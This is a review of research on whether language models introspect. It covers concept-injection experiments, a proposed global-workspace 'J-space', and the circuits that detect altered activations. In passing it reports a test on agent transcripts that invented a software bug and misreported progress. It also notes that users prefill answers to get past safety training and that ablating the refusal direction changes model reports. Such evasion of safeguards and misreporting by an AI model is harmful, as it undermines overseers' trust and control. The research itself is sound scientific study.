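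The base model in these comparisons is the same network after pretraining only. It already has a J-space, which supports the view that predicting text is enough to produce one. Post-training changes what the J-space contains. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and added that the pain was gone, the base model's readout at that point contained "pain" and "feels". The post-trained model's readout contained "dangerous" and "WARNING", well before its turn to answer. When the post-trained model played a character other than Claude, its readout at the start of its turn often contained "fictional" and "disclaimer", unlike the base model's.

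This fits the idea that monitoring its own behaviour becomes useful to a model only once it trains on its own output. For "BUT", the comparison with the base model is less informative than it looks, because the researchers took the preferences from the post-trained model. The base model may not have shared them, and so may have had nothing to object to.

The words also do not form a self-model separate from the model's picture of other people. When the researchers suppressed the J-space, Sonnet 4.5's language became flat and mechanical both when it described its own stream of consciousness and when it described what a person felt on opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance.

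A training experiment gives some evidence that what a model would say about its conduct is connected to what it does. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it on reflections that cited ethical principles. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the J-lens vectors for 176 words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the untrained model. So training the model on what it would say if asked to reflect changed representations that it used in uninterrupted tasks. Nanda remarks that many theories of how models work could have led researchers to try this experiment, so its success does not favor this theory over the others.

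### Broadcasting without a loop

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the *global workspace* in a theory of how the brain makes information consciously accessible. In this theory, many specialised processors work in parallel and without awareness. Only some information enters a shared workspace of limited capacity, which broadcasts it to all the processors. People can then report that information and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues compare only this function and take no position on whether models have experiences.

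Several features of the J-space correspond to those of a global workspace. It holds few separate ideas at once. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readout contained only about six of the words read so far at any time, and one or two at a single layer. Ideas also seem to enter the J-space fairly abruptly. When researchers fed the model blends of two country names in varying proportions, activations in the early layers followed the proportions smoothly, but from about 38% of the way up the network they settled near one country or the other. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) also reports that J-space vectors have unusually many connections, with about a hundred times as many components reading or writing them as ordinary directions in some parts of the network.

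Gurnee and colleagues concede that the broadcast takes place within one feedforward pass, whereas the brain uses recurrent loops. But they argue that a feedforward network can do anything a recurrent one can, for as many steps as it has layers. To compute for more steps than that, it has to write tokens.

In *Working Memory or Global Workspace*, the blogger izaktait argues that the J-space is a working memory rather than a global workspace, because a standard transformer cannot repeat the cycle a workspace needs within a single forward pass. In that cycle, competing units receive the winning message and then compete again.

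Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the absence of self-sustaining recurrent activity a key difference. At first sight, they write, language models lack the loop a system would need to model its own processes. But they name two mitigating factors: successive layers perform steps in sequence, as a recurrent network does over time, and producing tokens forms a loop that links present J-space contents to past and future ones.

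When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens's top-ranked number was 21 about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the last layers. After these three steps of arithmetic, no layers remained in which to describe them, as the depth budget would predict.

Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads in the middle layers that copy J-space vectors most faithfully from one position to another. Switching these heads off removed a third of the 25 top-ranked words from the readout in the worst-affected layers, compared with 14% for random heads. Doing so changed the next token at only 5% of positions. Some heads therefore carry unspoken J-space contents to later positions through the key-value cache. Dehaene and Naccache prompted an experiment in which the first word of a sequence determined the last. Preliminary results indicate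 that suppressing the J-space disturbed the model's prediction of the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were adjacent.

In the collection of replies, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study whether AI could be conscious, are more concerned about unity than recurrence. They distinguish three claims of increasing strength: that models have some representations available for report and reasoning, that these representations form one coherent stream, and that this stream is a global workspace as global workspace theory describes it. They find strong evidence for the first claim but only suggestive evidence for the second, because different concepts might become available through unrelated mechanisms. The third also requires specialised modules, which nobody has identified. They remain highly uncertain whether models have experiences.

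Higher layers can read lower ones without a loop, so whether a network can represent its own processes does not depend on the strongest claim. More relevant is Dehaene and Naccache's distinction between making information globally available and monitoring oneself, which includes detecting errors and representing what one does and doesn't know. They regard the J-space as meeting the first condition and see preliminary signs of the second. They propose testing whether the J-space encodes confidence, errors and the limits of the model's knowledge. A natural place to start would be the features for known and unknown names, which already control whether a model answers. An experimenter could alter them and check whether the J-space and the model's stated confidence also change. If only the refusals changed, the model would be using a signal about its own knowledge that it cannot report, much as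 it breaks lines using a count that never enters the J-space.

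## Experiments that alter a model's activations and ask whether it notices

A model's report about an activation is easiest to check when the experimenter put that activation there. In *concept injection*, researchers add a steering vector for some concept to a model's residual stream and ask the model whether it notices anything. The prompt is the same whether or not they add a vector, so the model cannot get the answer from the prompt. Singh and colleagues, who are sceptical about much of this research, accept that the design satisfies their condition of privileged access, but they and others dispute what kind of process produces the correct answers.

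### How concept injection works

Lindsey introduced the method, and most later studies follow much the same steps. Suppose that the concept is bread.

1. The experimenter gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and records the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the model's reply.
2. The experimenter repeats this with many other random words, and subtracts their average: v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words).
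3. In a new conversation, the prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half of the trials. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
4. From just before this question until the end of the model's reply, the experimenter adds the vector at the same layer, multiplied by a strength α: h′(l, i) = h(l, i) + α · v(bread).
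5. On control trials, the experimenter asks the same question and adds nothing.

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the reply was coherent, claimed to notice an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could pass by starting to write about the concept and then inferring from its own text that the concept had been injected. This happened when Lindsey added the vector for "amphitheaters" at a late layer. The model denied detecting anything, wrote that its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought.

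### Detection in Claude models

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did about as well. In 100 trials without a vector, the production models never claimed to detect one.

The method works only when the vector's strength is within a narrow range. The model does not detect a vector that is too weak, and if the vector is too strong, the reply is mostly about the injected concept. For example, a model with the "vegetables" vector wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even at moderate strengths, the model sometimes reported no injection although its reply showed the effects of one. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote that it detected no injected thought and that the ocean remained calm. The method succeeded most often with abstract nouns such as "justice" and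 "betrayal".

Lindsey also added vectors that do not stand for any known concept. Random vectors had to be much larger before the model reported anything, and even then it did so on only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones when added at twice the strength. With both kinds of vector, the words the model claimed to notice, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no visible pattern, and Lindsey suspects the model made them up. The model may still have been right that it noticed something.

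A model's ability to notice an injected concept depends on its training and on the question it is asked. Models that had only been pretrained often claimed injections that had not happened, and none correctly reported real injections more often than it reported false ones. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, the share of affirmative answers rose from 20% without an injected vector to 42% with one. But only 2 of the 50 answers showed any sign that the model had recognised the concept.

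### Making a forced word look intended

In another experiment, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced the model's answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models usually call such a word an accident. Detecting forced words is useful because users sometimes write the start of a model's answer to get around its safety training.

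When Lindsey added the vector for bread to the activations on the original sentence, Opus 4.1 was more likely to accept "bread" as intended, and it invented reasons why the word had come to mind. This did not happen when Lindsey used vectors for other words, or when he added the bread vector only during the follow-up question, after the forced word. The text was the same in every condition, so the model's answer must have depended on cached states from before the word appeared.

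Lindsey interprets this as the model checking the forced word against its earlier intention. A simpler explanation is that the vector made bread seem relevant to the sentence, so "bread" looked like a reasonable answer no matter who gave it. The model could still copy the sentence correctly, so the vector had not overwritten the text, but a word can seem relevant to a sentence that does not contain it. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by attributing the word to another person and asking whether *that* person meant to say it. If the vector changed this answer just as much, the effect would have little to do with the model's own intentions.

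### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

Lindsey's models are not open to outside researchers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the detection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. It counted detection and identification separately and excluded incoherent replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
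|---|---|---|
| Trials with a vector | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| Claimed to detect an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms in control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

Lindsey's 20% counts only trials in which the model both detected the change and identified the right concept, so it is comparable with the identification rates rather than the detection rates. The identification rates are somewhat lower, even though the grading accepted any closely related word.

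When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" in 74.8% of cases. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, and "dog" ranked high in both models. Even excluding "apple", the wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. The models seem to fall back on whatever word comes most easily, whereas one would expect a model with partial access to the content to guess a related concept, such as "cake" for "bread". When asked to name a word without any vector injected, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama hardly ever says "apple" in that case, so its frequent wrong guesses of "apple" remain unexplained.

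Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect *that* something has happened but not *what*, and that they get the concept right mainly because the vector keeps pushing them to talk about it. To test this, they added the vector during the prompt but not while Qwen wrote its reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often when the vector was added at the middle and late layers. The timing of the answers also fits their conclusion. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after about 15 words for vectors at layer 20 and about 43 words for vectors at layer 35, apparently because the vector takes a while to override the model's tendency to say "apple".

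They compare this to an influential account of human introspection by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, in which people often invent plausible explanations for their own thinking. The comparison fits the guesses better than the detection, because Nisbett and Wilson's subjects often failed to notice that anything had influenced them.

### An alteration that only the cache preserves

In these experiments the vector is usually still present when the model answers, so the vector can affect the answer directly. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (*Latent Introspection*, 2026) ruled out this direct effect in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. They added a vector at layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first part of the conversation, and stored the resulting keys and values. They then removed the vector and asked about the injection. They had also fixed the model's first reply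 in advance so that it contained no clue, which left the key-value cache as the only source of information about the injection.

They measured the probability of "yes" as the next word after "The answer is". When the prompt contained a plain description of the experiment, the probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, a difference too small to detect by sampling a few answers. They then added a document to the prompt that explained how the cache carries earlier states forward and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Because the probability rose so much more with an injection than without one, the document did much more than make "yes" a more acceptable answer.

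The wording of the prompt affects accuracy in ways that nobody has explained. The table shows accuracy with the same description of the experiment. Accuracy here is the average of the rates of correct answers on trials with and without an injection, so guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
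| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the same document in the prompt, Llama fell from well above chance to below it. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen did best, at 84%, when the researchers asked only whether some concept seemed particularly salient and replaced the document with meaningless text. That question is easier to answer without self-monitoring, because a concept that lingers in the cache is salient. The model also did about equally well whether the prompt correctly told it that the researchers had changed its activations or falsely told it that they had changed its weights.

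The model's last few layers make it less likely to say "yes". When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the logit lens on trials with an injection, the probability of "yes" was close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 and then dropped sharply. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late drop in both of their models on trials where the model denied an injection. Counting only models' answers may therefore underestimate how often their intermediate layers register an injection.

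### Training models to detect injections

Training can make detection far more reliable. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models on injections of 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the concept in 71.2%. The weakest, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3%. None of the seven models reported an injection on trials without one.

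They also explain why a network should be able to learn this task. Suppose that activations at the chosen layer vary from prompt to prompt around a mean μ with covariance Σ. If the natural variation is roughly Gaussian, the best detector for a known vector v computes a single weighted sum,

s = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

and reports an injection when s exceeds a threshold. Its accuracy depends on how large the injection is compared with the natural variation in that direction:

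signal-to-noise ratio = α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

With a threshold three standard deviations above the mean, false alarms occur on about 0.1% of trials. Doubling the injection strength, from a ratio of 2 to a ratio of 4, then raises detection from 16% to 84%. Gemma 2 9B showed this kind of jump after training, detecting no injections at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2.

The models learned to detect something like the presence of a familiar kind of vector, which is narrower than noticing that their activations have changed. When Rivera and Africa derived the vectors in other ways, detection stayed at 89% or more for those that pointed in much the same direction as the training vectors, but fell below 10% for those that pointed elsewhere, even at the same length. The training data partly account for this, because they included random vectors as examples to which the model should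 not react. The model therefore learned to answer, on those trials, that its activations had not been altered when they had.

The training also reduced Gemma's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 83% to 13%, though scaling down the weight change by a tenth recovered some of the lost accuracy without reducing detection. Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it.

Rivera and Africa show that training can teach a transformer to accurately report an alteration to its activations in a single forward pass, but this is little evidence of what models do without such training. A weighted sum with a threshold closely resembles the threshold rule that Singh and colleagues use as a counterexample.

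### A general push towards "yes"

Models answer "no" by default when asked about injected thoughts, so anything that disrupts their answers will tend to produce more "yes" responses. *Introspection or confusion?*, a blog post by the physicist Victor Godet, reports that an injection in the open model Mistral 22B changed its answer to an unrelated control question in the same pattern as its answer about introspection. Smaller Qwen and Llama models behaved the same way. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) similarly found that a shift affecting answers in general could fully explain Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success at yes-or-no detection.

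To test whether injections make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions to which the answer is "no". The model did not say "yes" more often, but such questions may be too easy. *Introspection or entropy?*, which covers 14 open models, traces the size of the shift to how confident the model was in its answer before the injection, and recommends comparing log odds instead of answers. As a made-up example, suppose an injection multiplies the odds of "yes" by 50 on every question. If the model gives a 2% probability to having an injected thought, the injection raises this to 51%. If it gives a 0.001% probability to humans being able to breathe underwater, the injection raises this to only 0.05%, so the control question would seem unaffected.

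Results from larger models are evidence against the idea that an injection pushes the answer towards "yes" equally on every question. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, an injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 80 when the model was given the informative document. An equal push on debatable questions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, should have greatly raised the average probability of "yes", which started near 50%. It changed by at most 8 percentage points. Lederman and Mahowald found that injections often multiplied the ratio of "yes" to "no" at the middle layers by 10 to 1,000 when the question was about injected thoughts, but lowered it for unrelated questions.

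There is also evidence of a narrower bias, which affects questions that are strange or that models often get wrong. In Pearson-Vogel's experiment, answers to questions that models often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 26 points, and under several prompts they shifted more than answers to the question about the injection. Lederman and Mahowald asked strange questions in the same form as the original, again announcing that half of the trials would be controls. At one of the settings where detection worked best, Qwen said that it could feel its hands on 29% of trials, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow on 16%. Without an injected vector, it always answered the cow question correctly. At these layers, the model claimed injected thoughts more often than any of the absurdities, so the bias explains only part of the detection rate.

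In their most difficult control, Lederman and Mahowald showed Qwen a transcript of the experiment with another model and asked whether the researcher had injected a thought into *that* model. When they injected a vector into Qwen's own activations, at many layers it said "yes" about as often as when the question was about itself. With injections at early layers, it said "yes" much less often about the other model than about itself. In an earlier version of the paper, they took this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They then presented the same long transcript as a conversation with Qwen, and the gap largely disappeared. They withdrew their earlier interpretation because the length and form of the prompt had mattered more than whose activations it was about. A shorter prompt about another model left some gap, but they no longer put much weight on it.

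A "yes" about another model does not necessarily show bias, though, because a network that detects something odd but not its source might reasonably answer "yes" both about itself and about the other model.

Experimenters can avoid the problem by asking a question that cannot be answered with "yes". In a test described in a comment under *Skepticism about introspection in LLMs*, the experimenter adds the vector to one of five sentences and asks the model which one. Godet writes that this kind of test worked even in small models and softened an earlier scepticism about introspection. Llama 3.1 8B, whose yes-or-no answers showed only the general shift, could also identify the altered sentence among ten, but only when the vector was added at an early layer.

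### Reports that bypass the state they describe

An answer that depends on the injection, and does not come from a push towards "yes", may still bypass the state it describes, as trained reports sometimes do. An intervention may create an internal state and, by a separate path, cause words that happen to describe that state correctly. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) discusses this problem.

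Naming the injected concept is especially open to this objection, because the vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely whether or not the model notices the injection. Detecting the injection is a better test, because there is no obvious reason for a bread vector to make the model report one. Morris and Plunkett originally thought that the detection question avoided the problem, but later added a note that it might not.

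The model might say "yes" because it is planning to write about bread, rather than because it has noticed the injection. The vector gives it a tendency to write about bread, and the prompt asks for the topic only after a "yes". Lindsey tested this by changing the last line of the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could write about bread after either answer. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials, about as often as before.

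Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also tried to design an identification test that the model could not pass just by saying the injected word. After removing the vector, they showed the model a numbered list of nine concepts in random order and asked for the number of the injected one. A vector for "death" does not make the digit 4 more likely. Under the best prompt, the readout at layer 62 picked "programming" in 99.9% of cases, "death" in 89% and "truth" in 86%, but never "cats" or "bread". Overall, it carried 1.66 bits of information about which concept they had injected, out of a maximum of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17.

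This shows that the concept survives in the cache in a form that later computation can use. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a trace can survive without the model recognising it as a trace. If a trace of "death" remains, the word "death" may simply stand out when the model reads the list. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit, and their data illustrate it, since the model identified the concept best under prompts with which it could not tell whether there had been an injection.

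Another possible shortcut is to report an injected thought because the prompt seems unlikely, without registering anything about the activations. Adding the bread vector makes words about bread more probable, so a prompt about neural networks fits poorly. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* calls this "probability matching". Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's first reply, "Ok.", with the name of the concept, "Bread.", which should make the text fit the vector a little better. If the model relied on this shortcut, detection should have become less frequent, but it became slightly more frequent at most layers. This is only weak evidence against the shortcut, because one word in a long prompt can't remove much of the mismatch.

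### Sensitivity to anything odd

In Lindsey's experiment, something was unusual on exactly the trials where the model's activations had been altered. A model that detected only that something was unusual would therefore give the same answers as one that detected the alteration. Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding "gaslight" trials, on which they manipulated only the prompt. The prompt began with a long series of statements that the model was obsessed with some concept, could not stop thinking about it and had to bring it up in every reply.

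When the models could answer only that a thought had or had not been injected, they often reported an injection on trials where only the prompt had been manipulated. Gemma 3 27B did so on 48.5% of these trials, compared with 11% of the trials with a real injection and none of the ordinary control trials. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had also reproduced Lindsey's result, made the same kind of mistake.

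Singh and colleagues then added a third answer, "prompt manipulation", and told the models that each kind of trial was equally frequent. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B in one version of the test:

| What the researchers did | Model said "nothing" | Model said "injected thought" | Model said "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Added a vector | 22% | 40% | 38% |
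| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

In more than three quarters of the trials with an injected vector, the model detected that something had happened, but it attributed this to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model's reports show sensitivity to irregularities in general and are not evidence that it monitors its hidden states.

The table offers weak evidence that the model can distinguish a real injection from a manipulated prompt. The model said "injected thought" more than twice as often after a real injection. But the rates varied widely between concepts, so the difference may not hold for most of them.

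Two features of the test weaken this failure as evidence against introspection. First, the manipulated prompts include an explicit statement that the model is obsessed with the concept, so they can be recognised just by reading them, yet Llama chose the right answer on only 28% of these trials. A model that fails the part of a test that requires no introspection may not have understood the task, in which case its errors on the other part are little evidence about introspection. Second, the researchers injected the vector at the layer where each model detected injections most accurately, which for Llama 3.1 70B was layer 2 of 80 in the main version of the test. A vector added so close to the input is not very different from a change to the words themselves.

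Models seem to separate injections from the text more easily at higher layers. Lindsey added vectors for unrelated words about two-thirds of the way up Opus 4.1's layers while it read a sentence. The model could often name the injected word when asked what word it was thinking about, and it could also copy the sentence when asked, without mixing the two up. This doesn't answer Singh's objection, because the test never required the model to identify where the extra word came from, and the vector alone could have prompted the answer. But the result suggests that a fair repetition of the three-way test should use higher layers.

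In some of Lederman and Mahowald's trials, the assistant replies to a description of the experiment with "Bread." instead of "Ok." When no vector was injected, neither Qwen3-235B nor Llama 3.1 405B ever reported an injected thought in response to this odd reply. Odd text is therefore not always enough to prompt such a report, although one stray word is a much weaker manipulation than a page of instructions to be obsessed.

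Singh and colleagues do not consider their test a full test of introspection. A system could represent its own states without knowing what caused them, and it could recognise injections by a characteristic trace without representing its states as such. Passing the test is therefore not enough to meet their second-order condition.

### Injected states and ordinary ones

Despite these objections, changing a model's activations without changing the prompt can cause the model to report correctly that something has changed. In Lindsey's terms, such a report is accurate, grounded and internal. General bias explains some of the published results, particularly in small models, but not those with matched controls or questions about location. As with the threshold rule, the answers alone cannot show whether the network represents its own state.

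The implications for a model's ordinary states are less clear, because no model encounters injected vectors in normal training or use. Lindsey points out that any mechanism for detecting them must have developed for some other purpose, and that the vectors may carry meanings for the model besides the intended one. The injection strengths at which detection works are also close to those that make the model incoherent.

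If models detect injections because the added concept is out of place, that ability may not help them report most of the states one would like them to report, which fit their context. In the Dallas prompt, for example, a representation of Texas fits the context, so an anomaly detector should ignore it. A model could therefore become very good at noticing injected thoughts without getting any better at reporting the intermediate steps of its own reasoning. It could also get better at reporting those steps without getting better at noticing injections, so Opus 4.1's failure to detect 80% of injections does not show that it would miss its own states at the same rate.

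The experiment with forced words is somewhat closer to ordinary use, because models disown such words even when nothing is injected. A more natural test could avoid artificial vectors by having a model choose a secret number in each of two runs. The experimenter would continue only if probes or patching showed that the model had stored a number each time, say 57 in the first run and 23 in the second. Patching the stored state from the second run into the first would then replace one ordinary state with another of normal size that suits the context. If the model reported 23, its report would depend on a state of a kind it produces itself. If it could also say that its number had changed, that would be much harder to attribute to a detector of unusual activations.

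## The circuits that detect an altered activation

Two 2026 studies of open models looked for the parts of the network that detect unusual activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how a vector injected into Gemma 3 27B leads the model to say that it detects a thought. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* examines three smaller models that had to say where in the prompt the vector was injected.

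### From layer 37 to layer 45

Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers. The researchers followed Lindsey's procedure with 500 concepts and added each vector at layer 37. On average, the model claimed to detect the vector on 38% of trials, but the rate was 100% for garlic, 91% for bread and zero for silk, mirrors and irony. It never claimed a detection on control trials, at least when the prompt numbered the trials from 1 to 10. ("Trial 30" reliably made it report a thought about apples.)

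To find which layers matter for detection, the researchers replaced each block's output in turn with that block's average output in runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP block in layer 45 had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This was also the only block whose output clearly raised detection when the researchers copied it from an injected run into an ordinary one. Replacing the output of whole attention layers had little effect.

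They then broke the MLP blocks down into features using transcoders, which imitate a block with more interpretable units, like the replacement model for Claude 3.5 Haiku. For each feature, they calculated how strongly it pushed the answer towards "Yes" or "No":

push = activation × d · (u(Yes) − u(No))

Here d is the vector that the feature writes into the residual stream, and u(Yes) and u(No) are the rows of the output matrix for the two words. The researchers call the 200 features with the strongest push towards "No" *gates*. In ordinary text, the top gate, which is in layer 45, responds to phrases such as "can't say no" and "oh no". During the experiment, it is most active when nothing is injected, and its activity falls as the injected vector gets stronger.

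When the researchers reset the gates in an injected run to their values without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. (The paper calls this ablation, although it switches the gates back on.) In the opposite test, they copied the gates' lowered values into runs without an injection, and the model claimed a detection in up to 25.1% of them. The 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes" made no measurable difference. The model therefore seems to report an injection mainly because something has switched off its default "No".

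The gates become less active both for a vector and for its exact opposite. A single feature cannot respond in this way, because it computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, so along any one direction its activity can only rise or only fall. It needs other features in between. In an invented example with one direction, let s be the amount of the vector, which is negative if the vector is reversed:

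c₁ = max(0, s)

c₂ = max(0, −s)

gate = max(0, 10 − 2c₁ − 2c₂)

Without an injection the gate is at 10. At s = 4 and at s = −4 it is at 2.

Gemma has hundreds of thousands of features that act like c₁ and c₂, which the researchers call *evidence carriers*. Each becomes more active as the disturbance in its preferred direction grows. Some are specific to a topic. For example, carriers for geological terms respond to "granite". Others respond to many concepts and, in ordinary text, to interjections and informal transitions. Carriers are most common in layer 38, directly after the injection, and the gates are between layers 45 and 61.

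For bread, the path begins at layer 37 with features for food and some unrelated features. These activate carriers over the next few layers, including one at layer 41 for informal interjections. The carriers then suppress the gates in layer 45 that support the answer "No", and the model says it detects an injected thought.

The link between carriers and gates is well supported. For six example concepts, removing the carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activity, while removing features with little connection to the gate left its activity nearly unchanged. The link between carriers and the final answer is less certain. Detection fell from 38.6% to 13.8%, but only after the researchers removed 441,000 features, and removing that many must disturb much else in the model. The top gate's activity also correlates only weakly (−0.23) with how often the model detects a concept, so this one gate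 cannot explain why the model detects some concepts, such as garlic, but misses others, such as silk.

The researchers also tested whether the model detects some vectors only because they point in a direction that means "yes". If detection depended only on that direction, the model could never detect both a vector and its opposite. They subtracted one concept's vector from another's and injected the difference and, separately, its negative. Among pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both injections in 23.3% of cases.

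This rules out a single "yes" direction, but not a more complicated bias towards "yes". The gates support "No" in general, so an injection that suppresses them should also weaken "No" as an answer to unrelated questions. *Introspection or entropy?* found such an effect in other open models, for example when they were asked whether the Earth is flat. The gates may partly explain that bias.

Naming the concept depends on other parts of the network. The researchers wrote the start of the answer so that the model had to name a concept. With the gates switched back on, it still named the right one in 46.2% of trials, down from 57.7%. Lederman and Mahowald had separated detection from identification using only the models' answers, and here the two also depend on different components.

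### Where the ability comes from

The pretrained version of Gemma 3 27B cannot distinguish trials with an injected vector from control trials. It claimed an injection in about 40% of trials with a vector and in 42.3% of control trials. To find out when the ability appears, the researchers used Olmo 3.1 32B, whose developers have published a checkpoint from the end of each training stage.

After pretraining, Olmo went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Next came direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each pair, training reduces the loss

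−log σ(β · [log(p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))])

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability that it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Olmo first separated the two kinds of trial after DPO.

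To find out which part of DPO is responsible, the researchers started from the supervised model and trained it further in different ways, each time with the same 5,000 pairs.

| Further training of the supervised model | Detection rate minus false alarm rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 |
| Imitating the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Imitating them, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | −15.6 |
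| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without the comparison to p₀ | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers randomly mixed up | +0.6 |
| DPO with preferred and rejected answers swapped | −21.8 |

Detection comes from the contrast between a better and a worse answer. The subject of the answers hardly matters, since pairs about mathematics alone gave +7.8 and multilingual pairs alone gave +14.9. Detection therefore appears in post-training, as one might expect of an ability that pretraining does not reward. It looks like a side effect, because the training did not have to reward reports about internal states, and the researchers did not find out how it arises. DPO also explains only part of the ability in Gemma, since applying it to the pretrained model gave +4.6 at best, compared with +38.2 for Google's released version.

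Preference training might build the detector, or it might only connect an existing sensitivity to the answer. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* leans towards the view that it builds the gates, because the top gate responds much more weakly to injections in the pretrained Gemma. However, the researchers looked for the gate in the pretrained model using transcoders trained on the post-trained model, which may fit the pretrained one badly. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper prefers the other explanation and compares detection to refusal. In the commenter's own experiments, pretrained models already represented sensitive content, and post-training connected that representation to refusal.

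The negative numbers in the table may support the commenter, because a model that reports an injection less often when there is one is still reacting to the vector. But the grading counted incoherent replies as failures to detect, which could also push the difference below zero.

### Detection that ordinary prompts do not bring out

Post-training also teaches models to deny that they have thoughts or inner states, which may hide some of their ability to detect injections. Researchers can find a refusal direction by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests, then remove it from the residual stream. Doing this in Gemma raised detection of weaker injections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. Four other open models also improved, by varying amounts. Removing a random direction of the same size did not generally help.

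The researchers raised detection even more by training a single constant vector and adding it at layer 29 on every trial. On 100 concepts not used in training, detection rose by 75 percentage points without any false alarms. Because the vector is the same on every trial, it carries no information about whether a concept was injected. That information must come from the network's own processing, and much of it doesn't reach the answer under the ordinary prompt. Opus 4.1's 20% may also be an underestimate, although nobody outside Anthropic can repeat these interventions on that model.

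The improvement did not extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. With the constant vector in place, Gemma recognised text that somebody else had written into its answer in 16.1% of cases, down from 36.3%. When a hint changed its answer to a multiple-choice question, its written reasoning mentioned the hint less often (21.5% of cases on one benchmark, down from 37.5%). Its replies also became about half as long. The researchers conclude that the vector produces a more assertive style of reporting. If detecting injections, recognising one's own text and explaining one's answers all relied on the same faculty, strengthening it should have improved all three.

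### Finding the altered position

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* asks the model where an activation was changed instead of asking a yes-or-no question. The prompt lists ten numbered words. The experimenters either add a concept vector to the activation at one of these words or change nothing, and the model has to answer with the word's number or "none". They look only at the scores for the first output token, so the model can't infer the answer from text it has already written, and they don't need a second model to grade the replies.

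The researchers used digits, letters and number words as labels, each in order and shuffled. Mean accuracy over these six versions was 54% for Qwen3-4B, 44% for Llama 3.1 8B and 66% for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. When there was no injection, the models answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of cases, respectively. Llama's average includes a rate of only 13% with shuffled digits.

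Two groups of attention heads matter, and both act at the last position of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. *Gate heads* lie in the middle layers and influence whether the model names a position at all. The researchers used an optimisation procedure to choose 32 of them per model. The one or two *router heads* in each model lie in the layer just above and influence which position the model names. They attend to the token directly after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token after a different word, Qwen named that word's number in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%.

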